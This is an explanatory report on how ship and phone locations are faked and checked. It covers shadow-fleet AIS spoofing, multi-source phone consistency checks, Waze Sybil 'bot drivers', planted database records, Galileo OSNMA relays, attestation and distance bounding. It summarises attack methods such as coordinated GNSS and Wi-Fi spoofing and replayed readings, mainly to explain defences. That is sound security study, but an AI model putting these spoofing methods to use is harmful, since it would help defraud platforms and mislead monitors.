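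h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026) puts the number of tankers at 12 or more, six of which broadcast two positions at once. The investigators, from Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London, concluded that the ships were using identical devices. All the false positions had frozen at 08:13 UTC, and they lacked the small movements that waves and currents cause even at anchor.

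A monitor has to check what the agreeing ships have in common besides their location. Counting the ships alone could have led a monitor to blame a transmitter on shore, but a receiver that follows a false broadcast calculates one position, not two. A regional transmitter would also have affected the ferries and grain ships around the tankers. The tankers were all under sanctions, and nearly all had taken the Russian flag within the past year.

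Motion tests would catch some of these tankers more easily than others. A ship whose reported position alternates between two places 800 kilometres apart fails the speed test repeatedly. One that reports only the frozen point fails when its position first jumps there, but afterwards its reports look like those of a ship at anchor.

### False tracks that break no rule

A careful falsifier can also avoid the jump. Suppose a tanker stops to load while its AIS reports that it is still sailing at 12 knots. The false track begins at the ship's true position and each report is consistent with the last, so the Kalman filter's predictions are nearly perfect. After a day, the reported position is 288 nautical miles (about 530 kilometres) from the ship. The track passes every test, provided it also returns smoothly to the true position at the end.

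Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their search also misses displacements under 5 kilometres, episodes under 30 minutes and windows in which fewer than 70% of points are anomalous. Its hotspots exclude errors that affect only one ship. They therefore call their totals a lower bound, although that holds only if false alarms are rare.

Global Fishing Watch, which monitors ships from satellite data, found four tankers broadcasting elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea in February 2023 while they were hundreds of miles away. Other crews are less careful. Lloyd's List reports that the tanker Atila broadcast an improbable speed and course during oil transfers off Morocco, which exposed the deception, much as abrupt turns did for the Cathay Phoenix.

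AIS data alone sometimes can't show whether an odd but possible track is real or falsified. In December 2025, at least two tankers from the Russian port of Novorossiysk appeared to hug the coasts of Georgia and Turkey instead of crossing the Black Sea directly, which made the trip about 70% longer. Insurance Journal's *Russian Oil Tankers Cleave to Turkish Coast to Cut Drone Risks* (2025) notes that the ships might have been avoiding drones or sending false positions.

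A ship can also broadcast its true position under a false identity. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026), a repost of a British newspaper report, describes "handshakes" in which a tanker and a fishing vessel pass close to each other and swap AIS identities. If they swap when only a few hundred metres apart, neither track contains a suspicious jump. The swap may still show in later behaviour, for example if a vessel identified as a trawler follows the tanker's route to an oil terminal.

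Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports a marked rise in spoofing incidents in 2025 and lists cloned identity numbers among the methods. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data for detecting spoofing, but the shipping cases from 2026 are consistent with its findings.

### Checking without the ship's help

A phone app can compare several sources on the same device, but the owner may control all of them. Someone monitoring a ship can observe it directly by satellite, and the captain has much less influence over what the satellite records.

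Satellite radar sends out microwaves and measures the reflections, so it works at night and through cloud. A large steel ship appears as a bright spot, and an analyst can often estimate its length. The length would expose a handshake, because a tanker is far longer than the fishing boat whose name it has taken. Analysts usually can't distinguish two similar tankers by radar. Optical images show hull shape, deck layout and colour, which may be enough to recognise a particular ship, but they need daylight and a fairly clear sky.

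Satellites can also locate a ship by its radio emissions, such as pulses from its navigation radar. If two satellites receive the same pulse at different times, the time difference multiplied by the speed of light gives how much closer the ship is to one satellite than to the other. Further measurements narrow this down to a position. This works when AIS is off, but not if the crew also turn off the radar, which is dangerous in crowded water or fog.

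With all three methods, the monitor must still match an observed ship to an AIS track. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) analyses a Markovian approach to doing this for radio emissions, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Matching gets harder as the time between the observation and the nearest AIS report increases. At 12 knots a ship covers 11 kilometres in half an hour, and in a busy strait several other ships may be within that distance.

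Disproving a false position is often easier than finding the ship. One clear image of empty sea at the reported place and time is enough to disprove the position, whereas the tanker could be anywhere within several hundred kilometres. The image of New Konk both disproved the false position and located the ship, because it showed the ship where its AIS transmissions had stopped.

Schuler (2026), in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*, reports that Kpler, a ship-tracking company, agreed in October to add daily satellite images from Airbus. Between two daily images, a tanker can still travel more than 500 kilometres, or meet another ship for a few hours and leave.

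### What the seizures rested on

In June 2026, British commandos boarded the tanker Smyrtos from helicopters in the English Channel. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Defies Sanctions* (2026), a repost of a BBC article, the tanker was carrying more than 100,000 tonnes of crude from the Russian port of Ust-Luga and was the first suspected Russian shadow vessel that British forces had seized. The article puts the shadow fleet at more than 700 ageing ships.

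The case seems to depend on the ship's flag. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026), which reposts the Russian outlet EADaily, says the British authorities are trying to prove that the Smyrtos was falsely flying Cameroon's flag. A ship without a valid nationality has much less protection from boarding on the high seas.

Other seizures also seem to have been based on grounds other than AIS data. In *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs counts more than a dozen tankers detained in EU waters in 2025 and 2026, and notes that several European countries have begun checking tankers' insurance. In January and February 2026, the US Coast Guard seized several more in international waters for carrying Venezuelan and Iranian oil. The institute doesn't attribute these cases to falsified positions. False tracks may have helped the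 authorities choose which ships to watch, but there is little public evidence of how often they did.

Shipowners appear to have responded to the seizures by moving ships to the Russian flag. h.ua reports that more than 80 ships did so between July and September. According to FleetLeaks, the maritime data company Windward found no falsely flagged tankers loading Russian oil in the two months before September. A genuine flag removes one reason for boarding a tanker, but the crew can still falsify its position.

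## Can cross-checks expose a false location?

A monitor can check a tanker's location by buying a satellite image, which the captain cannot alter. Banks and ride-hailing platforms have no comparable check for phones, but they can compare a phone's satellite position with its other location sources, with records from earlier visitors to the same place, or with nearby phones. Agreement is good evidence only if the same person could not easily have falsified both records.

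### Sources on the same phone

Suppose a phone calculates three positions along a straight road. GNSS puts it at 0 metres, with a typical error of 5 metres. Wi-Fi puts it at 400 metres, with an error of 30, and the cell towers put it at 380 metres, with an error of 150. To judge whether two sources really disagree, we divide the gap between them by their combined error:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

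For GNSS and Wi-Fi, this gives 400 / √(25 + 900), or about 13 standard deviations. Ordinary measurement errors would almost never produce such a gap, so at least one source is wrong. Wi-Fi and the cell towers agree closely, so GNSS is probably the wrong one.

A phone that only averages its sources would miss this. A common method weights each source by one over its squared error, so GNSS counts 36 times as much as Wi-Fi here, and the average is only 11 metres from the false GNSS position. This is a simplified explanation of why Android's fused position stays close to a false satellite fix.

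If somebody falsifies both GNSS and Wi-Fi to 0 metres, the two agree perfectly and only the cell-tower reading differs, by 380 / √(25 + 22,500), or about 2.5 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, honest readings differ by that much in about 1% of checks, so the mismatch is weak evidence. Larger lies produce stronger evidence. A driver who falsely claims to be at an airport 10 kilometres away creates a mismatch of 67 standard deviations with the cell-tower reading, while one who shifts his position by 300 metres creates a mismatch of only 2.

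Engineers have long used redundant measurements to check satellite navigation. *Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM) tests whether the measured distances to the satellites are consistent with one another. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate a position, and any four in a good arrangement give a position that fits their distances, even if one distance is wrong. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can detect the error because no single position fits all the distances. With a sixth, it can identify the faulty satellite by leaving out each one in turn, because the remaining five distances fit a single position only when the faulty satellite is left out. RAIM works well for an occasional fault, but not against a transmitter that imitates all the satellites consistently, because the false distances then fit one false position.

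Liu and Papadimitratos extended RAIM to the phone's other location sources in two papers from 2025. In the October version, the software picks subsets of the transmitters in range and calculates a position from each. A subset needs at least four satellites, or three Wi-Fi access points, cell towers or Bluetooth devices. The method doesn't require identifying the false transmitters first, because some subsets should contain only genuine ones. Ten satellites give 848 subsets and 15 access points give 32,647, so a phone may have to test a random sample of the subsets.

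The software then smooths each subset's positions over time, using the phone's motion sensors to rule out movements that the phone didn't make. Each subset also gets an estimated error. Finally, the software scores how well the position that the app received fits all these estimates. In simplified form, with three kinds of source, the score is

inconsistency = 1 − (a_GNSS × a_Wi-Fi × a_cell)^(1/3)

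where each a measures how well the app's position agrees with the subsets from that source. This is a geometric mean, which one bad disagreement can pull down a long way. If the three values are 1, 1 and 0.001, their ordinary average is 0.67 but their geometric mean is 0.1. The software raises an alarm when the inconsistency exceeds a threshold.

It can also try to recover the true position by averaging the positions from all the subsets, discarding those unusually far from the average, and repeating this until no such outliers remain.

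### How many honest signals have to survive?

The method relies on some honest transmissions getting through. Liu and Papadimitratos prove that detection is possible as long as one system keeps enough honest transmitters to fix a position, such as four satellites or three access points. Their condition for recovering the true position from a coordinated attack is stricter, because the honest subsets of transmitters must outnumber the corrupted ones. If a phone receives twelve satellites and no other signals, the condition holds when two are false and fails when three are. Wi-Fi and cell towers help by supplying more honest subsets.

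However, the proofs treat ordinary measurement errors as negligible. In the worked example, a genuine cellular estimate survived but was too imprecise to give a clear warning. Attackers can also announce any number of fake access points. Twenty fake ones form over a million subsets, compared with 32,647 from 15 genuine ones. Detection can withstand some of this, since a few strong disagreements still lower a geometric mean, but the averaging step in recovery is more vulnerable.

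*Coordinated position falsification* means falsifying several sources so that they agree. Liu and Papadimitratos put the price of blocking the satellites and imitating only Wi-Fi at under $50. To make the satellite position agree with the Wi-Fi position, an outside attacker also needs equipment that imitates satellites, which costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. The researchers also relayed the phone's internet traffic through a server near the false position. They report that the combination got past security-sensitive apps that compare satellite, network and internet-address positions.

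Requiring several sources to agree makes a location considerably harder to fake for someone who has to transmit false signals. It helps much less against a driver who has altered his own phone, because software that can change one reading can usually change the others.

### How well did the extended check work?

Liu and Papadimitratos first tested it at Jammertest, an event in Norway where researchers can legally study live jamming and spoofing. They made 68 drives around the village of Bleik, each lasting 10 to 20 minutes, with Android phones in the car. The organisers attacked satellite reception but did not imitate Wi-Fi or cell towers.

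The researchers tested coordinated attacks on five walks in Kista, a district of Stockholm. They fed the false satellite signals into the phone through a cable so that nobody else would receive them, and broadcast the false Wi-Fi announcements over the air. In the subtlest of three attacks, the false position started at the true position and drifted about 150 metres away.

On the Norwegian drives, the method caught 80% of falsified position fixes while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine ones. When allowed to wrongly flag 10%, it caught 90%. The main claim is that it improves detection by up to 62% over other methods. In the coordinated test, it outperformed the researchers' earlier method by 41% to 48% and a detector of fake access points by at least 50%. These figures seem to be differences in percentage points. The earlier method did badly because it treated Wi-Fi positions as reliable, so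 it used one false position to confirm another. The detection tests left out the cheap attack because Liu and Papadimitratos consider jamming relatively easy to detect.

These error rates apply to individual fixes. A ten-minute trip recorded at one fix a second has 600, so at a rate of 5% an honest driver would set off 30 false alarms. A platform would do better to flag only trips in which, say, half the fixes fail, much as the studies of ship tracks required errors to persist. This would remove nearly all the false alarms if they were scattered at random. But a row of tall buildings can disturb reception for several minutes, causing many of an honest driver's fixes to fail together.

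The May 2025 version, called the Guardian Positioning System, formed its satellite subsets from whole systems such as GPS and Galileo instead of individual satellites. For the coordinated test, Liu and Papadimitratos used three walks of about 1.5 kilometres each. They merged recordings from another route into the data instead of broadcasting false Wi-Fi or cellular signals. The method outperformed its rivals by up to 58% and detected attacks in about four seconds on average.

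On the Norwegian drives, both versions caught about 90% of false fixes at a false positive rate of 10%. The reported lead over Google's fused position and network positioning was 18% to 24% in the May version and 9% to 18% in the October version. The size of the lead evidently depends a good deal on how the researchers set up the comparison, so the detection rates are more informative. At least in the May version, those rates leave out small deviations, because a fix counted as false only if it was more than 30 metres from the true position.

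Recovering the true position was harder than detecting the attack. During the Norwegian attacks, the recovered positions had a median error of 75 metres, compared with 34 metres for Google's fused position. Their average error was lower, at 254 metres compared with 303, so the method helped mainly by reducing some of the largest errors. In the coordinated test, the method had a median error of 33 metres, compared with Google's 96. Positions with an error of that size could be used to warn a passenger that she is in the wrong part of town, but not to recalculate her fare accurately.

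### What phones check today

Phones seem to do very little of this themselves. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, list RAIM as not currently available on smartphones and find little evidence that phones can resist or detect spoofing. This is partly because apps have limited access to the receiver. Since 2016, Android has given developers some raw satellite measurements, which let Liu and Papadimitratos run their check as extra software in less than a second per cycle on ordinary phones. But Android doesn't expose the earlier stages of the receiver, where many of the best detection methods for specialist equipment work.

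Apps can still use several clues in the raw measurements. A receiver automatically turns down its amplification when it picks up more radio power, so a sudden drop in amplification can reveal a nearby transmitter. The phone's clock error may also jump when it switches to false broadcasts. Motion sensor readings can be inconsistent with a reported turn or stop. Argo and colleagues warn that amplification readings differ between phone models, so it is difficult to set one threshold for all of them.

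Two experiments suggest that phones may already reject some false locations that are very far from the true one. In the first, researchers tried to make three Android phones report a position 144 kilometres away. The phones picked up the false broadcasts but often left them out of the position calculation. The researchers thought that genuine broadcasts on a second satellite frequency, together with Wi-Fi and cellular positioning, had protected the phones. In the second, they tested 18 phones, jamming the genuine broadcasts before sending false ones for a position only 12 kilometres away. Far more of the phones reported the false position. The shorter distance may have contributed to this, but so may the jamming or the different phones.

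All these checks work best when the phone's owner is the victim. Liu and Papadimitratos assume that the attacker cannot change how the phone calculates its position, but a driver with an altered phone can. The platform may still catch him if he changes only the final coordinates and the app also uploads a list of the access points and towers in range. If he falsifies the list too, the phone's data will be consistent, and the platform will have to compare that data with something he doesn't know.

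### Signal strengths that earlier visitors recorded

Yang and colleagues' defence against forged journeys checks each reported position against data from other customers' phones. The phone must upload the signal strength (RSSI) of nearby access points with every position. Walls, vehicles and shop fronts affect these strengths in ways that are very hard to predict from a map. A forger may be able to look up which access points are on a street, since public databases list many of them, but he won't find out how strong each signal is two metres from a particular doorway. A large platform can know this because other customers' phones have recorded it.

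Suppose a phone reports a strength of −60 decibels for a café's access point, where a number closer to zero means a stronger signal. The detector looks for earlier records within 2.5 metres of the reported position, which Yang and colleagues call reference points. For each one, it takes all the records within 3 metres and counts how many show −60 for that access point. If there are two reference points, 1 metre and 2 metres away, and the shares are 40% and 10%, the nearer one gets twice the weight:

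confidence = 2/3 × 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.10 = 0.30

If every earlier phone had recorded a value between −75 and −85, the confidence would be zero. The full formula also gives less weight to a reference point with few records nearby. The detector repeats the calculation for the strongest access points at each of the 30 positions in a one-minute trip. A trained classifier then uses all the results to classify the trip as real or fake.

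A replay is difficult to detect when the attacker once made the trip and kept the readings. The platform would recognise an exact copy, so he has to shift the positions by a metre or more, as in the forged routes described earlier. His readings then come from slightly different places than the ones he claims. Yang and colleagues made their test forgeries this way, leaving each signal strength unchanged or altering it by one decibel at random. The detector caught over 94% of them when, on average, more than four reference points lay within 2.5 metres.

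A more careful forger might do better. The classifier was trained on forgeries made by the same method as those in the test, and the random changes didn't fit the readings to their new positions. A driver who works the same airport road every day has dozens of recordings of it and could use them to estimate how the strengths change from one metre to the next. No test has shown how well the detector would detect forgeries made this way.

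The platform also needs a lot of data. Having four reference points within 2.5 metres requires about 0.2 records per square metre, or 2,000 for each kilometre of a road ten metres wide. A car travelling at 48 km/h and reporting every two seconds produces about 38 records per kilometre, so the platform needs more than 50 trips along the road. A busy shopping street might supply that many trips in an hour, but a lane between farms could take months, and by then some of the routers may have moved.

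### Why the countryside is harder

Where there is little Wi-Fi, the platform can use cell towers instead, but these are much worse at distinguishing neighbouring positions. By default, an Android phone reports at most four towers at a time. A tower is also usually much further away than a shop's router, so its signal strength hardly changes when the phone moves a metre or two. A replayed reading therefore still looks plausible in its new place. When Yang and colleagues applied their Wi-Fi method to cellular data from a walking test, it was right only 69.4% of the time. Half the trips were forged, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

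The detector uses a different calculation for these areas. It estimates where each tower is, then predicts the signal strength at the reported position from earlier records at similar distances from the tower. For example, if phones recorded −70 decibels at 150 metres from the tower and −72 at 156 metres, the detector predicts −71 at 153 metres. The confidence is 0.5 for an exact match, 0.27 for a reading one decibel off, and less than 0.01 for one five decibels off. If the earlier records show the signal getting stronger rather than weaker with distance from the tower, the detector sets the confidence to zero.

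In a village near Nanjing, this raised accuracy to over 85% when more than seven reference points lay within 5.6 metres, a density of about 0.07 per square metre. Walking trips were the hardest to judge because the phone moved little between readings. They had been the easiest in the Wi-Fi tests because the areas where people walked had more records and the access points were closer.

An accuracy of 85% is still too low for automatic penalties. If the detector were equally accurate on honest and forged trips, it would flag 15% of honest ones. If only one trip in a thousand were forged, over 99% of its flags would be wrong. Combining the result with other evidence would help, but a rural driver would still face more suspicion than a city driver for reasons unrelated to his conduct.

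### When the reference data are wrong

A detector that checks a phone's location against a database can be no more reliable than the database. In the Norwegian tests, most positions calculated from Wi-Fi and cell towers were within 200 metres of the truth under normal conditions. During the attacks, most of the errors were between 600 and 700 metres, even though nobody was imitating the access points or towers. Liu and Papadimitratos attribute these larger errors to location databases corrupted by reports from phones under attack.

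Errors that an attack leaves in a Wi-Fi location database can harm honest users long afterwards. If the database places a café's router half a kilometre away, an honest customer's satellite position will disagree with her Wi-Fi position, and the check will wrongly flag her location as false even though it is working as intended. The errors can also help a forger if they happen to put the transmitters near his claimed location.

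These databases also become inaccurate without an attack, because some access points are on phones or buses, or are routers whose owners have moved house. To remove the mobile ones, Liu and Papadimitratos asked a language model whether a network's name and manufacturer suggested a fixed place or a moving hotspot. This should catch a network named after somebody's phone, but not a café's network that the database has put on the wrong street.

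Somebody can also submit false records deliberately, which is most effective in areas with few honest ones. Suppose a forger submits twelve records for a place, all with the signal strength he intends to report there later. If the place has only four honest records, his twelve make up 75% of the total, and his later reading looks normal. Outside a shopping centre with 200 honest records, they would make up less than 6%. The defence by Yang and colleagues assumes that the platform's past records are accurate, so it would treat the planted records as evidence.

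A platform can limit the damage from false locations by counting each device once, discarding old records and giving little weight to new accounts. It can also compare a sudden change with independent surveys. But counting devices helps only if each one belongs to a different person, and a Sybil operator can make one computer look like many devices.

### Traffic jams made of software

The navigation app Waze estimates traffic from the positions of its users' phones and lets users report accidents and other hazards. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) described a Sybil attack in which many fake devices, called "bot drivers", reported false positions. They created traffic jams on Waze's map and influenced the routes it gave other users.

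Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, greatly reduced the computing resources needed to run the attack on a large scale. They replaced emulators, which imitate a whole phone in software, with small scripts that send only the messages the app would send. They ran 1,000 virtual vehicles on a single server and, after checking that no real users were nearby, moved them slowly along an empty Texas highway in the middle of the night. A traffic jam appeared on Waze's map within five minutes and stayed there throughout the hour-long test.

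Large numbers mattered because Waze gave extra weight to the majority. From experiments with fast and slow virtual cars, Wang and colleagues inferred this rule:

speed = (majority speed × larger group + average speed × smaller group) / all cars

If three cars report 15 km/h and one reports 60, the plain average is 26 km/h, but the rule gives 18 because it gives more weight to the majority. This is a sensible way to ignore one driver who has stopped for petrol, but it also lets an attacker who can outnumber the real drivers largely decide the result.

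False accident reports from Waze appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later without any verification, although false traffic jams did not. Comparing the two maps would not have exposed a false accident, because the report on Google Maps came from Waze.

Some simple checks make virtual devices more expensive to use. *Exploiting Social Navigation* proposes using information from mobile carriers and analysing users' behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether a supposed driver's internet address belongs to a mobile network, but note that an attacker can send the traffic through a mobile data plan. Verifying phone numbers has a similar weakness, because people can get disposable numbers.

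### Have these phones ever met?

Wang and colleagues' main defence relies on real phones passing one another on the road. When two phones appear to be close together, the server instructs one to briefly broadcast a random Wi-Fi network name and the other to report the name it detects. If the reported name is correct, the server records that the two phones were near each other.

The range suits traffic fairly well. In tests with two cars driving on a highway at about 65 miles per hour, the second phone picked up the name 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, but less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. The server doesn't need to repeat the check every time two users pass each other, because the record of a meeting can stay valid for months.

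Over time, the meetings form a graph in which each phone is a point and each meeting is a line. Real drivers meet many other real drivers, so most of the graph is densely connected. The attacker can fake meetings between virtual phones because they control both sides. But to connect virtual phones to real drivers, the attacker needs a real phone on the road, which Wang and colleagues call a gateway. However many virtual phones there are, only a few gateways connect them to the rest of the graph.

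An algorithm called SybilRank looks for this pattern. It gives some trust to a few known points, such as Wi-Fi access points in hotels or cafés, and lets it spread along the lines. At each step, every phone divides its trust among the phones it has met, giving more to those it has met often.

Suppose the trust has reached the ordinary drivers, each of whom has met ten others and holds one unit. Each driver passes a tenth of a unit to each of those ten connections and gets about one unit back. An attacker's gateway that has also met ten real drivers receives one unit as well. If the attacker also uses it to vouch for 90 virtual phones, that unit is split among 100 connections, and each gets only 0.01. The algorithm divides every phone's trust by its number of connections and treats the lowest-ranked phones as suspects. The spreading has to stop after a few steps, because the trust per connection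 would eventually even out and the virtual phones would rank no lower than real ones.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of 10,000 real users and 1,000 virtual phones. With one gateway, the chance that a random virtual phone ranked below a random real one stayed above 98%, even when the gateway had recorded 50,000 meetings. The attacker needed at least 500 gateways to reduce this chance to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Smaller groups of virtual phones were somewhat harder to find, probably because fewer phones shared the trust that came through the gateway. For a group of 20, the chance was 90%.

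Even with a good ranking, the platform must decide how many phones to block. For one comparison, Wang and colleagues treated the lowest 10% as virtual. In a network of 10,000 real phones and 1,000 virtual ones, this rule flags 1,100 phones, so even a perfect ranking would flag 100 real users. With only 20 virtual phones, the rule would flag at least 982 real users. Many would probably be people who had met few others, such as new customers and drivers in remote areas.

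Yang and colleagues object that methods based on contact between phones need another user nearby with the app running, and often there isn't one. This is a serious problem for a platform that wants to verify a particular trip. It matters less for the meeting graph, which is used only to check whether a phone's user has met enough people over several months. But the graph provides no evidence about where the phone was on any given day, so a driver with a long and honest history could still falsify a route.

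It also doesn't stop groups of real phones. Each of the 99 phones in Simon Weckert's handcart could have answered the challenge and come within range of passing drivers' phones. Phones on a rack that report a false location would have more trouble, since they can't detect a network name broadcast across town. But a failed challenge is only weak evidence against them, because a lorry between two cars can also cause a failure.

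Later research has shown that the problem extends beyond Waze. Liu and Papadimitratos cite a 2022 paper by Eryonucu and Papadimitratos on Sybil attacks against Google Maps.

The cost estimate for beating the meeting graph may also be too high, because Wang and colleagues assume that 500 gateways require 500 physical phones. A correct answer proves only that some phone heard the network name. That phone could pass the name to other accounts, so one phone in one car might serve as many gateways. The server could limit how many accounts may answer from the same spot, but this would also affect real users on a full bus. A stronger defence would have to tie each answer to a particular device and prove that the device was nearby.

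## Can a location be proved rather than inferred?

Comparing sources of location data shows how well they agree, but someone who controls all of them can make them agree. To prove a location, a platform needs something a cheat cannot produce, such as a signature made with a key the cheat doesn't have, or a reply that arrives too soon to have come from further away, even at the speed of light. Both are available, but each proves something narrower than "the driver is at the airport".

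### How Galileo signs its messages

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from each signal's arrival time and the message the signal carries about the satellite's orbit and clock. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), operational since 24 July 2025, authenticates the message.

There is very little room for it. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), a satellite has 600 bits for authentication data every 30 seconds, and an ordinary digital signature would take up most of that. Galileo therefore attaches short codes called tags. In simplified form:

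tag = shortened F(K, satellite, time, message)

K is a secret key, and F is a function whose output nobody can predict without K. A receiver must verify at least 40 bits of tag, so a random guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

The receiver needs the key K to check the tag, but anyone who has K can also forge a tag. Galileo satellites therefore broadcast the message and its tag first, and normally release K in the next 30-second block. The receiver then recalculates the tag and compares it with the one it stored. A forger can't use K by then, because receivers reject any tag that arrives after its key is public.

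The receiver also has to know that K came from Galileo. The operators generate the keys as a chain, in which each key is the result of applying a one-way function H to the next:

K₁ = H(K₂), K₂ = H(K₃), and so on

The sender creates the last key first and releases the keys in the opposite order. Anyone can apply the one-way function H to a new key and check that it leads back to an earlier one, but nobody else can calculate the next key before its release. A full digital signature protects the root of the chain.

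Galileo's message authentication, OSNMA, works only if the receiver knows roughly what time it is. If the receiver's clock is ten minutes slow, a forger can use keys that Galileo has already released to create valid tags for false messages. Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, says the receiver needs a time source other than the satellites, accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) examines attacks on this synchronization.

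### Who can use it in 2026?

Many receivers need only new software to do the check, according to the European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026). In mid-2026 the EU's space programme agency, EUSPA, listed 28 compatible products, mostly for surveying, vehicles, drones and precise timing. None was a phone, although the list isn't exhaustive. An app usually can't do the check itself either, because many Android phones give apps little or no access to the navigation messages, as Argo and colleagues note.

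The largest compulsory use of OSNMA is in lorries. Since December 2025, every newly registered lorry and bus in the EU has needed an OSNMA-equipped tachograph, the device that records driving time and breaks. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also mentions a chip with OSNMA built into its hardware. The chip is for wearables and asset trackers, and could eventually help cargo owners.

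A missing authentication is weak evidence of manipulation. In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy tested a prototype in Calgary for the receiver maker Hexagon. It authenticated the messages 99.87% of the time on an open rooftop, but less than 79% of the time among the tall buildings downtown, mainly because interruptions left the receiver without all the data it needed. A platform that rejected every unauthenticated position would have rejected about a fifth of the genuine ones there.

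### Why a genuine signal can give a false position

Pirsiavash and colleagues also tested their prototype at Jammertest, the Norwegian trial, in 2023. It raised an alert whenever the testers forged navigation messages or authentication data. But when they rebroadcast genuine signals, the prototype confirmed the messages as authentic even though the calculated position was false.

Suppose an accomplice's antenna at the airport picks up the satellites and relays the signals live to a transmitter beside a driver's phone at home. The relay delays every satellite's signal by the same time τ, so the phone measures

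ρⱼ = ‖p_airport − αⱼ‖ + c·(δt + τ) + εⱼ

The phone has to solve for its clock error anyway, so it treats the delay τ as part of that error and calculates the position of the airport antenna. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* explains that the delay does not affect the calculated position. Every authentication tag is valid because Galileo did send every message.

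The main sign of a relay is the extra clock error it causes. A relay over 10 kilometres adds at least 33 millionths of a second. Pirsiavash and colleagues say that a receiver already tracking the satellites, or one with an outside source of time, could notice a delay of more than a few milliseconds. OSNMA's own clock requirement is far looser, at 30 seconds. Light travels 9 million kilometres in that time, so OSNMA can rule out a recording from the day before but not a live relay.

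An attacker can also keep the genuine messages but change the apparent arrival time of each satellite's signal separately, so that the receiver calculates a position other than that of the relay's antenna. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service is meant to make this harder. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The satellite broadcasts an encrypted ranging code on another frequency, and the receiver stores a short sample. Once Galileo has released the right key, the receiver decrypts a copy of the expected code and checks that it matches the sample at the expected time. An attacker can't generate the code in advance, but a live rebroadcast of the whole frequency band would include it, so the receiver would still have to detect the delay.

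The service was still in development in August 2026, and Wang and colleagues built a simulator because researchers had little access to real signals. Even with the service, the EU does not guarantee the position a receiver calculates and has no plans to certify receivers. A valid OSNMA tag proves that Galileo produced a particular message, but not where anyone received it.

### What attestation certifies

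OSNMA can't help if a driver has altered his phone's software to report a different position. The usual defence is attestation, which also relies on a secret key.

The manufacturer puts a private key in a protected part of the phone's hardware, which can sign data with the key but never releases it. As the phone starts up, each piece of software calculates a fingerprint of the next one before running it, and the protected hardware records these fingerprints. Later, the platform sends the phone a random number, and the hardware signs it together with the fingerprints so that the driver can't reuse an old signature. The platform checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of approved software.

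A valid attestation statement proves that hardware holding a certified key recorded approved software at start-up. It doesn't rule out undiscovered software flaws, and anyone who extracts a key can certify any number of fake phones until the manufacturer revokes it. The statement also has to cover the position report. Otherwise an unaltered phone could pass the platform's checks while an altered one supplied the coordinates.

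Attestation makes some other evidence more useful. Android marks a position when another app has supplied it, and Argo and colleagues describe a detector that reads this mark. An altered operating system could hide the mark, so its absence is much stronger evidence that no app supplied the position if the phone has passed attestation.

An unaltered phone still passes attestation when it receives false radio signals. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, stray signals from a satellite simulator reached phones within about 10 metres, and many of them showed the wrong date or time although nobody had tampered with them.

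Attestation would be more useful if the approved software resisted false signals, but Argo and colleagues found no type of phone defence that could exclude the false measurements and restore a trustworthy position. Receiving two satellite frequencies should help when an attacker imitates only one, but many phones that do so still got their position wrong in real attacks, apparently because their chips used the first frequency to find the second. A chip that searched for each frequency independently kept the right position. Argo and colleagues think chip makers are best placed to build in such protection, since apps can't change how the receiver uses the signals.

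### Timing the reply

A navigation satellite only broadcasts, so a platform can't use it to question a particular phone. Over a two-way link, a verifier can send an unpredictable question and time the answer. The device can't answer before the question arrives, and neither message can travel faster than light. If the round trip takes time t, the device's distance d must satisfy

2d ≤ c·t, so d ≤ c·t / 2

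If a reply arrives within 1 millisecond, the device can be at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light (300,000 km/s × 0.001 s / 2 = 150 km). A cheat can delay a reply to seem further away, but can't shorten the travel time to seem closer. A fast reply therefore proves that the device is near, while a slow one proves very little, since it could come from the next street over a congested network.

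A proof of proximity suits a platform checking a driver who claims to be at the airport, because the driver wants to seem near. It is less convenient for someone who wants to prove he wasn't somewhere, because he has to prove he was close to a different place at the time.

Over short distances, the time a device takes to calculate its answer matters a lot. If a phone needs 5 milliseconds to sign the question, and the verifier can't separate that time from the travel time, the bound grows by 750 kilometres. *Distance bounding*, which the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in 1993, keeps the slow calculations out of the timed part. In one version:

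1. The device chooses a string of secret random bits and commits to it in a way that prevents later changes.
2. The verifier sends random bits one at a time. The device immediately replies 0 if the bit matches its next secret bit and 1 if it doesn't.
3. After the timed exchange, the device reveals its string and signs everything that both sides sent.

To appear nearby, a distant device would have to reply before each question arrived, so it would have to guess, and it would be right half the time. Over 20 rounds, its chance of guessing every answer correctly is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. The timing hardware has to be very precise, because an error of a microsecond changes the measured distance by 150 metres.

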